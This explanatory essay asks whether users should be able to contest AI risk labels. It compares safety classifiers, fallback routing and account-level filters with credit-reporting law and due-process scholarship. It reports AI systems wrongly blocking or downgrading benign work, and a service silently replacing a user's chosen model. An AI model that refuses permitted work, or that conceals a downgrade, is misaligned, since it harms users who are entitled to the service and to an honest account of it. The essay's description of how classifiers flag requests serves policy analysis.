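# Should users have a right to contest the risk labels that change how an AI treats them?

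## How AI services label users and what a label changes

A risk label is an AI service's judgement that a request, an account or a person may be dangerous or vulnerable, which the service uses to change how it responds. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, mostly use automated systems to produce these labels. They say most requests pass without consequence. When a label applies, the service can send a question to a weaker model, slow the answer, tighten the filters on an account, switch on restrictions meant for teenagers, or close the account. The most serious outcome is a report to the police, which OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company makes when it finds a credible and imminent risk that a user will harm somebody else.

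Credit-reporting law lets people see the file lenders consult about them, dispute entries and have errors corrected. Nobody has settled whether users of AI services should have the same rights over risk labels. The answer depends largely on what the labels are, how long they last and what users can already do about them.

### One message, from score to action

For example, a network administrator might ask Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, to write a working exploit for a flaw in a server that the administrator runs. A safety classifier, which is an automated model that scores text or behaviour for a given kind of risk, checks the request. If the score is above a set threshold, the request gets a label, and the label triggers the action Anthropic has chosen for that category of risk. Suppose the classifier for offensive hacking scores this request 0.83 on a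 scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.8 (both numbers are invented). The label then triggers a fallback, which means that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable. If the score had been 0.78, Fable would have answered, and the administrator would have seen no sign that a classifier had run.

The administrator means no harm, so most people would call this label a false positive, a label put on a request or person that does not deserve it. The opposite error is a false negative, a dangerous request or person that the classifier fails to label. But "false positive" is ambiguous here. The classifier looks for a subject, exploit-building, and the request really was about exploit-building, so the label is accurate for the text even though it is wrong about the person. A right to correct errors would plainly help someone whose question about a soup recipe was labeled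 as virology. It is less clear how it would help the administrator, who needs an exception more than a correction because the request was exactly the sort of thing Anthropic wanted the classifier to catch.

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests but also flags more harmless ones. This trade-off is worst when the dangerous cases are rare. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where it says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to medical screening, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 can flag more healthy people than sick ones. In the same publication, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

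A classifier block also differs from an ordinary refusal, in which the model itself declines to help. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes the two for developers because both reach their software under the same "refusal" code, and only an extra field identifies the classifier responsible. A user who sees only an unhelpful answer may have trouble telling which happened.

### Requests and accounts, danger and vulnerability

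The administrator's label is a request-level label, which covers only one message or conversation. An account-level label stays with the account and affects later conversations, including ones on unrelated subjects. The difference matters to anyone who wants to contest a label, because a user can often escape a request-level label in a minute by rewording the question or starting a new conversation. Neither step removes an account-level label, and the user may not know that there is one.

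Labels also differ in the kind of risk they describe. A danger label means that the user might hurt other people, for instance by building malware or a pathogen. A vulnerability label means that the user might come to harm, because the conversation shows signs of acute distress or the service's age prediction suggests a minor. Failing to label a dangerous user may lead to strangers being harmed, while failing to label a vulnerable one mainly puts that user at risk. The labels also differ in how far the user's own word can settle whether they are correct. An adult wrongly treated as suicidal is usually the best source of evidence about the mistake, but a person in a real crisis may deny being suicidal just as firmly.

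### Anthropic's fallback from Fable to Opus

Anthropic considers its Fable models capable enough in cybersecurity and biology that misuse could cause catastrophic damage, and it presents switching some requests to other models as a condition of offering Fable to the public. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request for offensive hacking techniques, a large share of dual-use biology (virology, toxicology, drug design) and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. As of December 2026, flagged biology and model-development requests go to Opus 5, and flagged hacking requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning rather than sending them to another model. The company calls the safeguards intentionally broad and does not currently recommend Fable for professional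 biology research.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected apps, so content the user did not type can trigger a block. For example, when someone asks Claude to summarise a folder of documents, a paragraph that a colleague wrote or a web page that the model fetched on its own may trigger a fallback.

Users are fairly well informed by industry standards. A notice tells them that the model has switched, and the new answer is labeled with the name of the model that produced it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to edit the message or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with frontier model development without telling users. After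 an outcry, it dropped the secrecy and apologized, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded.

Developers who use Claude through the API, which lets other software call the model, learn somewhat more. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a refusal response that names a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and gives a short explanation. Both fields are empty when the refusal fits no named category. According to the same document, benign work can trigger the categories for hacking, biology, model development and general harms.

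The remedies are informal, and none guarantees that someone will review the individual case. Users can edit the message and retry, but Anthropic warns that switching back to Fable without editing may produce the same result while the original request remains in the conversation. They can also press "Send feedback", which Anthropic says helps it narrow the classifiers. People with legitimate professional reasons can apply to verification programmes, a form of trusted access.

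A false positive can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, reasoning-extraction and model-development classifiers block before any answer appears. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and it chose these categories because they had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Its help article doesn't give the rates, so a biologist charged for several mistaken blocks cannot tell from it how unusual that is.

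Other parts of the process are also hidden. The documented API response has no field for the score, the threshold or the passage that triggered the label. For developers who turn fallback on, the service also keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over a conversation, and it can send later turns straight to that model without trying the first one again. It stores a scrambled fingerprint of the conversation for this purpose, not the text, and the response still names the model that answered. The use of account signals matters more to a user who wants to dispute a label. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which covers the similar safeguards on the Opus models, includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals" among Anthropic's efforts to block fewer legitimate requests, but it does not list the signals. If an account's history affects whether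 a request is blocked, then what looks like a label on the request partly rests on a judgement about the account, which editing the message does not change.

### Stricter filters for repeat violators

Anthropic discloses, in general terms, that it makes account-level judgements. According to its *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company runs detection models on prompts and may block a response when they flag harmful content. If a user repeatedly violates its policies, it may temporarily apply "enhanced safety filters", which make those models more sensitive. It removes these filters after a period with few or no violations.

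Raising a filter's sensitivity has roughly the same effect as lowering its threshold for blocking a message. Suppose the ordinary threshold is 0.8 and the enhanced one is 0.6. A message that scores 0.7 gets an answer on most accounts but is blocked on an account with enhanced filters. That user therefore has individual messages blocked because of a label on the account.

Anthropic doesn't say how many violations turn the filters on or how long a user must go without violations before they are turned off. More importantly, it doesn't say whether flags raised at the higher sensitivity count as new violations. If they do, a mistaken label could last longer because the account would be flagged for messages that would pass on other accounts. A careful design would avoid this by counting only what the ordinary threshold catches. There is no evidence that the problem occurs, but a labelled user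 has no way to check.

The article does not describe any specific notice to users placed under the enhanced filters, and the remedy it offers is an email address for feedback. Anthropic acknowledges in the article that its features produce both false positives and false negatives. The article is undated and still refers to products in open beta, so it may not reflect current practice.

### Codex users flagged for cyber risk

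OpenAI began rerouting requests from suspected hackers in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex for its coding agent, Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifier-based monitors that check for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and accepted that legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, would occasionally trigger the monitors.

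OpenAI began rerouting requests before it began notifying users. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a message, and other versions were due to do so within days. API logs showed which model had answered. Users who thought a flag was mistaken could report it with the "/feedback" command, or regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. OpenAI recognised that verification would not suit everyone and planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases.

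OpenAI still used account-level checks in the summer of 2026. Shortly before GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT that July, it told users that a high volume of risky cyber or biology requests could lead to additional checks on every request from the account, whatever the subject. Activity in Codex could affect requests in ChatGPT, and vice versa. The checks were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them. Users could retry a request on a faster, less capable model, but OpenAI would not switch them to it without telling them. A thumbs-down on a response helped OpenAI improve its systems, but the company said this feedback "does not immediately remove account-level checks".

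By the end of July OpenAI had rewritten the article. The new version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions checks on the whole account. It says that a notice does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. It suggests that users narrow the request, give a thumbs-down or, if clearly benign work is blocked repeatedly, message Support with the exact wording of the notice and the time. It is unclear from the new version whether OpenAI had ended the account-level checks or only stopped describing them.

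Complaints from August make the second possibility hard to dismiss. On OpenAI's community forum, in a thread titled *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a paying subscriber reported a network log in which the browser requested GPT-5.6 Pro and the server responded with GPT-5.5 mini. Another user, in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, reported the same substitution with no notice of a fallback, and said service was normal again on 26 August.

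The closing reply in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, posted in OpenAI's name, attributed such limits to "account activity", which it said could restrict even paying subscribers. It declined to give details of the checks but said that the system reassesses access automatically. This is weak evidence about safety labels in particular, because the activity might have been password sharing or automated scraping. OpenAI also wrote that it had worked on a fix, which suggests that part of the problem was a fault. But the reply does suggest that a service can replace the model a customer selected because of a judgement about the account, without telling the customer.

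Vetting reduces these interruptions but doesn't end them. In November 2026, OpenAI warned users it had approved for security work that it might still block, slow or reroute their requests.

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's other rerouting system is for users who may be vulnerable. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. A reasoning model spends longer working through a problem before it answers, and in OpenAI's tests such models followed safety guidelines more consistently. Unlike suspected hackers, users labelled this way were not moved to a less capable model, but they lost the model they had chosen, and often the style of conversation they had chosen it for.

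Testing began later that month and drew an angry reaction. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that the routing was temporary and worked message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This gives users a very limited right of access, since it helps only those who already suspect a switch. The Decoder noted that the switch became obvious only to users who asked, and that the scope had grown from acute distress to sensitive or emotional topics in general. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying subscribers objected to being unable to turn the routing off.

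According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October 2025 the company began sending these conversations instead to an updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that it judged just as good with people in distress. In December it removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that sensitive queries also stopped going to the reasoning model, partly on the grounds that the newer GPT-5.2 Instant could handle them.

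OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced a label that lasts beyond a single message, the "safety summary". A specially trained model writes these short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or intent to harm others. ChatGPT can draw on them in a later conversation, and may then withhold details or try to calm the user when it would otherwise have answered normally. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

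The notes can help the model recognize risks that a single conversation may not show, such as when a user asks about medication doses the day after writing about wanting to die. With the notes, OpenAI measured a 39% improvement in safe responses on suicide and self-harm cases that spread over several conversations. They are also the closest thing in either company's products to an entry in a credit file, because they are written statements about a person that are kept and consulted later. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, which is good but implies that some contained errors. The announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct the notes about themselves. OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, where a mistaken note would put the user under suspicion of wrongdoing.

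### Where a formal appeal exists

Both companies accept appeals, mostly from people who have lost access. At Anthropic, a banned user can log in with the banned account and fill out a form, and the Safeguards team can then investigate. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused for unusual activity can click "Request a review". A user who has received only a warning can contest it by email. Anthropic's appeals page doesn't describe a way to contest a fallback or enhanced filters.

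OpenAI follows a similar pattern for developers. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation with suspicious traffic above certain thresholds can lose access to the most cyber-capable models. If the organisation thinks this is a mistake, it can ask Support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. The people who use a developer's product have less recourse. Developers can attach a code, called a "safety identifier", to each user so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the others. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that after a high-confidence violation the block applies to all future requests under that identifier, and that OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". The warning and deactivation notices go to the developer, so the blocked person depends on the developer even to learn what happened.

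Users can usually respond to softer labels by sending feedback, but unlike an appeal, feedback doesn't oblige the company to reconsider the user's own label. A thumbs-down may improve a classifier for everybody next month without changing the sender's label. This is reasonable for labels on single requests, because rewording a question is much faster than a formal investigation, and the label would stop having any effect before anyone reached a decision. It is harder to defend for labels on accounts, which can affect weeks of work, although these often expire on their own as well.

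One OpenAI policy came close to a proper dispute procedure for a soft label. In the June 2026 text of *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would notify users of temporary usage restrictions, that they could contact Support if they thought a restriction was mistaken, and that OpenAI would restore access if it found no violation. The August complaints suggest that the notice did not always arrive. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access*, current in December 2026, lists no appeal for users whose accounts have been flagged and who have fewer models to choose from. It advises them to review the policies, secure the account, and try again later.

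## How credit-reporting rights work and where they stop

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970, is the main US law on the files that lenders, insurers and employers consult about people. It gives people the rights to access, dispute and correct their records, which are the same three rights at issue for risk labels. But it covers only certain records that certain organisations hold, and it doesn't cover most risk labels.

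Credit reporting involves three kinds of organisation. The Federal Trade Commission's edition of the statute, *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018), defines a consumer reporting agency as any organisation that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports on them to others, whether for fees, for dues or as a nonprofit cooperative. A furnisher is a company that sends information to the agency, such as a bank or a debt collector. The third kind, such as a lender, landlord or employer, obtains the report and acts on it.

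The information can concern a person's character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of life as well as their finances, as long as someone uses it, or expects to, to decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose the Act lists. A note that someone seems dangerous could fit that description.

### One disputed debt, from refusal to correction

Suppose a bus driver applies for a car loan and the lender turns her down, partly because her credit report lists a $600 dental bill as unpaid. She paid the bill a year ago, but the debt collector never updated its records.

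The lender must send her an adverse action notice, which tells her that the decision went against her because of a report about her and names the agency that supplied it. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must also give the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered hers. It must tell her that she has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and that she can dispute its contents. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it.

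She then asks the agency for her file. The agency has to disclose all the information in it, the sources, and the names of everyone who obtained a report on her in the past year (two years if the report was for a job). She finds the dental bill, tells the agency the entry is wrong and encloses her receipt. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* recommends also contacting the company that supplied the information.

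The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets the deadlines for handling the dispute. The agency has five business days to send the debt collector the dispute and all the relevant information she provided. The collector must investigate and report back to the agency. The agency must finish its own reinvestigation, free of charge, within 30 days of receiving the dispute, or up to 45 if she sends more relevant information during those 30 days. The agency can stop early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous, for instance because she gave too little information to investigate. It then has five business days to tell her why and what information is missing.

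If the collector confirms the payment, the agency must correct or delete the entry. The same applies if the collector has lost its records and nobody can verify the debt, so the driver doesn't have to prove that she paid. If the collector insists that she still owes the money, the entry can stay, but she can add a statement of her side. The agency may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it. Later reports that contain the entry must note the dispute.

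The agency must send her the results and a revised report within five business days of finishing its investigation. At her request, it must also notify any lender she names that received the old report in the past six months. A deleted entry can return only if the collector certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the agency must tell her when that happens. None of these steps requires the lender to reconsider the loan, so she may have to apply again.

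If a company breaks these rules, the driver may be able to sue. For a willful violation, she can recover either her actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages and legal fees. For a negligent violation, she can recover only actual losses and legal fees. She can sue the collector for failing to investigate after the agency passes on her dispute, but not merely for supplying false information, so complaining only to the collector would leave her with less protection. Under the FTC's text of the Act, only public authorities can enforce the lender's duty to send the adverse action notice.

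The Act also allows some secrecy. When a federal agency uses a report to decide whether an employee should have access to classified information, the agency's head can withhold the usual notice if it would endanger someone's safety or seriously jeopardize the investigation. Once the investigation ends, the employee receives a copy of the report without the classified parts.

### Reasons under equal-credit law

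The adverse action notice identifies the report that counted against the driver, but not exactly why the lender refused her. A separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is mainly a law against discrimination in lending, entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the specific reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Under Regulation B, which implements the law, a lender has to give the main reasons it actually relied on, such as a short credit history or too much debt relative to income. It cannot say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

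Under equal-credit law, a bank that refuses a loan has to give reasons even if it relied on its own records rather than a credit report. In that respect, the law is a closer model for risk labels than credit-reporting law. The refusal categories that Anthropic sends to developers come close to such reasons. OpenAI's forum reply about "account activity" is more like the answers that Regulation B rules out.

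However, equal-credit law gives an applicant a right to the lender's reasons, but not to an investigation if she thinks a reason is mistaken. She has to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act for that, and it helps only if the mistake came from a credit report.

### How accurate the files are and how well disputes work

Congress ordered the FTC to measure the accuracy of credit reports. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes the study that produced the main results, completed in 2012, and a follow-up. Three national agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, made up most of the industry. They kept files on about 200 million people, using information from roughly 30,000 suppliers, known as furnishers.

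The researchers recruited 1,001 people whose credit scores, ages and locations matched those of the wider population. Pilot studies had found that people with low scores were less likely to take part and more likely to have errors in their reports, so the researchers sent them more invitations and offered them $75 instead of $25. Each participant went through their reports from all three agencies by phone with a researcher. They reviewed 2,968 reports in all, according to the FTC's announcement of the results.

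When a participant found an error that could affect their credit score, a researcher drafted a dispute letter. The participant signed and posted it, so the agencies had no sign that it came from a study. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained the reports again. FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit scores, then recalculated the scores of participants whose reports had changed.

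| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged an error that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

The last row matters most to borrowers, because lenders may offer better terms to people in a better tier. More than half of the 129 people had their score change by fewer than 20 points, and nine of them saw it fall.

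These figures only approximate error rates. The FTC counted an error as confirmed when an agency changed the report after a dispute. But agencies also have to change entries that nobody can verify, so some of the deleted entries may have been true. Some disputed entries that agencies left unchanged may also have been false: 56 people got none of the changes they asked for, and another 109 got only some. People also have little reason to dispute errors that help them, such as a missing late payment.

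A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 people whose disputes had left at least one entry unchanged. Of these, 37 accepted that the agency had been right, and 84 still thought at least one entry was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up, most often because the matter no longer seemed important to them. Forty percent of the 121 said they had never received a notice that the agency was keeping the entry, though some may have forgotten it after a year. Of 202 people whose reports had changed, only two saw a deleted entry come back.

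Critics have mostly objected to the quality of the investigations. In *Automated Injustice* (2009), which the FTC cites, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center argued that agencies reduced each dispute to a short code and that furnishers often did little more than check the entry against their own records. If the mistake came from those records, the check will confirm it. After the 2012 study, the industry changed eOscar, the system that carries disputes to furnishers, so that furnishers could see the documents consumers sent and had to look at them before finishing an investigation. The FTC's account of this change relies on the head of the industry's trade association.

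A free complaint procedure can attract heavy use. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024 (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). These totals cover all financial products, but PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) linked the changes to credit reporting. The bureau blamed social media influencers and credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge entries on their behalf. It revised the process in June 2026, and filing a complaint now takes more steps, according to Gerstner (2026) in *The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints*.

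The surge suggests that an AI company with hundreds of millions of users would need some way to sort disputes, especially if users could pay others to file them in bulk. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already filters some disputes by letting furnishers decline to investigate those that credit repair firms send them directly. The surge doesn't show that credit files have become less accurate, or that most of the complaints were baseless.

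### The terrorist alerts in TransUnion v. Ramirez

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan Maxima from a dealership in Dublin, California. The dealership ran a credit check, and a salesman told him they would not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy the car in her own name.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh described how such errors arose in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion sold an additional service that compared consumers' names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names and marked anyone who shared both with a person on the list as a "potential match". Thousands of law-abiding Americans share a name with someone on the list, so the service produced many false positives. Comparing dates of birth as well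 would presumably have ruled out many of them.

Ramirez called TransUnion the next day and asked for his file. The company sent it that day, but without the alert. It told him about the alert in a second letter but left out the summary of his rights, which would have explained how to dispute it. A right of access is much less useful if a company can leave out the entry that caused the trouble. TransUnion eventually removed the alert, after Ramirez had consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

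Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, by the Federalist Society's account, and an appeals court approved about $40 million. The Supreme Court then reversed the judgment by five votes to four, holding that only people who had suffered a concrete harm could seek damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent misleading reports to businesses about 1,853 members of the group, and those people could sue over the accuracy of their files. The other 6,332 could not, because no business had received their alerts during the seven months the case covered. The Court compared their alerts to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer.

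Justice Clarence Thomas called TransUnion's misconduct "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress" in a dissent quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*.

TransUnion's alerts were technically true, since everyone who shared a name with a person on the list was a "potential match." But the Court found that being labeled a potential terrorist did much the same harm as being labeled a terrorist. By that reasoning, cautious wording such as "may be dangerous" would not make a risk label harmless if an AI company passed it to others.

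Most risk labels stay inside the company, like the letter in the drawer. But an AI company that moves a subscriber to a weaker model because of a label has used the label against them, even if no outsider has seen it. Nobody had used the alerts against the 6,332 people during the period at issue. A subscriber who pays for GPT-5.6 Pro and receives a weaker model has arguably lost money, which the Court readily accepts as a concrete harm. The subscriber would still need to identify a law that the company broke.

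### Records that a company keeps for itself

The Fair Credit Reporting Act would rarely give AI users a right to contest their risk labels. Its definition of a consumer report excludes information that concerns only the reporting company's own "transactions or experiences" with the person. A company that uses such information only for its own decisions also isn't supplying reports to anyone. For example, a shop can stop accepting cheques from a customer whose last two bounced, and the Act gives the customer no right to see the shop's notes.

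Nearly all the labels that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, such as Anthropic's enhanced safety filters and OpenAI's safety summaries, are based on what users did in the company's own products. Keeping such records does not make either company a consumer reporting agency. European data-protection rights, by contrast, extend to records that a company keeps for itself.

The exclusion has a sensible rationale, since a record that only one company uses usually does less harm than a shared one. Someone with a bad credit file faces the same problem at every bank that consults it, while someone whom Anthropic has flagged can start afresh with OpenAI. Competition also gives the company some reason to avoid mistakes. This argument is weaker for a security researcher who needs one of the strongest models, because only a few companies offer them. It would be weaker still if those companies shared their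 labels.

### Labels that pass between AI companies

Technology companies already exchange some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A company can share a new method of attack without identifying any user, in which case the Act would not apply.

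In 2023 the Tech Coalition, another industry group, launched Lantern, a child-safety programme whose members share information about particular accounts, such as email addresses and usernames connected with violations of their rules on child sexual exploitation. Each company is then supposed to investigate for itself before it acts.

OpenAI also passes on judgements about individuals when it notifies developers that it has blocked one of their users.

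Whether the Act would apply to sharing depends on how the companies arranged it. Suppose Anthropic told OpenAI directly that a user had tried to build malware with Claude. The exclusion for a company's own experiences would probably cover that message, and it probably covers OpenAI's notices to developers too. But if OpenAI then passed the information to Google, it would be reporting Anthropic's experience, which the exclusion doesn't cover. If OpenAI did this regularly, it would start to look like a consumer reporting agency. A shared database would look even more like one, since it would collect labels from many companies to supply to others. Running the database as a nonprofit or funding it through members' dues would not exempt it, because the Act's definition includes both arrangements.

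Whether the Act covers the labels would also depend on their purpose. Besides credit, insurance and employment, the Act's list of purposes includes a legitimate business need for information in a transaction the consumer initiated, or in a review of whether the consumer still meets the terms of an account. A decision about whether someone may keep using a model looks a lot like such a review. A court might still read this language narrowly, and companies could argue that labels on business accounts are not about consumers. Coverage is not certain, but I think the argument for it is at least credible.

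If a shared database counted as a consumer reporting agency, its operator would have to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", disclose files on request and investigate disputes. The AI companies that supplied the labels would be furnishers and would have their own duty to investigate. A company that moved a user to a weaker model because of a shared label might also owe that user an adverse action notice, since an adverse action can be any decision on a consumer's transaction or account that goes against the consumer's interests. These duties give companies a reason to share attack methods instead of users' names.

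### Paid debts and predicted misuse

Even if the Act did apply, its dispute procedure would work poorly for some labels. A receipt can settle whether the bus driver paid her dental bill. But "This person may misuse the model" is a prediction, and a harmless user has no record that could prove they won't misuse it.

Credit-reporting agencies must delete information that nobody can verify. This works for debts because an investigator can check the entry against separate evidence, such as a bank record of the payment. The rule is harder to apply to an AI company's danger labels. If verifying a label means proving that the user intends harm, the company could hardly ever do it and would have to delete almost all of them, even those that are correct. If the company only has to confirm that its classifier produced the score, it could verify almost every label without catching the wrong ones.

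Credit law treats predictions differently from the entries in a person's file. Agencies don't have to include "risk scores or predictors" when they disclose a file, according to the FTC's text of the Act. A separate provision lets people request their credit score, the range of possible scores, and the key factors that lowered their score, usually no more than four. But an agency that distributes another company's score doesn't have to process disputes about that score. A person who thinks the score is unfair mostly has to dispute the entries behind it. In the FTC's study, participants challenged entries, the agencies changed some of them, and FICO recalculated the scores.

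An AI company could give users a similar right to dispute the facts behind a label. A user might show that an intruder sent the flagged messages, that the suspicious passage came from a web page the model had fetched, or that a safety summary attributed a fictional character's suicidal thoughts to the user who wrote the character. The company could then remove the mistaken information and run the classifier again. Mistaken identity is a common complaint in credit reporting too. The FTC found that more than 80% of disputes over debts in collection alleged that the debt belonged to someone else.

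This kind of right would do little for the network administrator who asked for an exploit, because the record of that request is accurate. Similarly, a loan applicant with several late payments may be sure she will repay the next loan on time, but the Act gives her no right to make a lender believe her.

Lenders can test their predictions because they see which of the borrowers they accept later default. When an AI company's classifier blocks a request, the company usually doesn't find out what the user would have done with the answer, so a blocked attack and a false positive can look identical in its records. A reviewer who reran the classifier on the same text would learn nothing new. To correct a mistaken prediction, the reviewer would need further evidence, such as who the user is and why they asked.

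## The case for full rights of access, dispute and correction

The labelled person often has the evidence a reviewer would need. The network administrator, for example, knows who runs the server. Supporters of full rights conclude that users should be able to see, dispute and correct their risk labels, much as people can with their credit files.

The arguments come mostly from legal scholars writing about welfare software, credit scores and marketing predictions, several of them years before chat assistants existed. The basic demand is older. In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare convened a committee on computerised databases. Its report called for accurate records and a right to correct wrong entries, and later privacy laws built on it, according to the lecture slides *Contestability and Law*.

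### From welfare software to private predictions

In US law, due process means that the government must give people notice and a hearing before an impartial decision-maker when it takes away their liberty or property. Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was undermining this guarantee. Agencies were using software to end people's Medicaid and food stamps, keep them off planes and remove them from voter rolls, often without adequate notice. Programmers also accidentally changed the rules when they turned them into code. For example, Colorado's benefits system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars.

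Citron wanted every automated decision system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Hearing officers would learn that computers make mistakes, and would have to explain in detail why they had relied on a computer's decision. Agencies would test their software on hypothetical cases and publish its code. But Citron accepted that national security might outweigh a person's right to advance notice of being on the "No Fly" list. An AI company could claim a similar exception for labels meant to stop people from building weapons.

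In *The Scored Society* (2014), Citron and Pasquale extended the idea to scores that private companies produce. They acknowledged that constitutional due process doesn't bind credit bureaus, but argued that its values should still guide regulation because scores affect whether people can borrow, work or rent a home. Under their proposal, any firm with data on more than 2,000 people would have to let them inspect and dispute the data and learn where it came from. People would also learn when a firm shared their score. Ideally, the calculations would be public, but where trade secrets deserved protection, they accepted a closed review in which the scored person sees only part of the evidence.

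*Big Data and Due Process* (Crawford and Schultz, 2014) comes closest to covering risk labels, because its proposal deals with predictions about people. An earlier draft gives the example of a health insurer that refuses to cover a customer because it predicts a disease. The retailer Target inferred from customers' purchases that some of them were pregnant. It had not collected that fact from anyone, so privacy rules about collecting data did not protect them. A safety classifier similarly infers something sensitive from ordinary behaviour. Crawford and Schultz would require companies to tell people what they had predicted and let them challenge the data and the logic. A neutral arbiter, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could examine evidence that was too sensitive to disclose.

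By 2021, most American proposals for regulating AI relied on rules for whole systems, such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argued for adding an individual right to challenge AI decisions. They classified ways of contesting a decision along two axes. The first runs from fixed rules, such as a reply within 14 days, to looser standards, such as a reply within a reasonable time. The second runs from mainly guaranteeing a procedure to also establishing when the person should win. The second axis matters a great deal for users like the administrator.

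These scholars still need a reason to impose such duties on private companies, which can generally choose how to run their products. Wisniak (2025) finds one in human rights law in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, which is about the use of language models to moderate online content. Human rights treaties bind states, but the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights also give companies a responsibility to respect those rights and help people obtain a remedy. The Guiding Principles are a weaker basis than a statute, and most of the case for full rights rests on four more direct arguments about accuracy, dignity, power and dependence.

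### Facts the classifier lacks

According to the accuracy argument, a label is a conclusion drawn from limited evidence. The labelled person often has more evidence that would change it, and asking them is usually the easiest way to get that evidence. A company that wants accurate labels should therefore let people see and respond to them.

While Glenn Rodríguez was in prison, an official assessed him with COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether someone will reoffend. According to Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), the official answered "yes" to one question when the correct answer was "no". Rodríguez could recognise the mistake because the question was about him. He also managed to show that it mattered, which is normally impossible for someone who doesn't know how the tool weighs each answer. So access to the inputs may not be enough. People also need a way to find out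 whether correcting an input would change the result.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined whether obtaining evidence was linked to winning in 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, while those who obtained none won one of 11.

The gap is weaker evidence for access rights than it looks. Stewart acknowledges that it almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and there were only 11 finished cases without evidence. The coding may also have widened the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and challengers who can do that probably have better cases to begin with.

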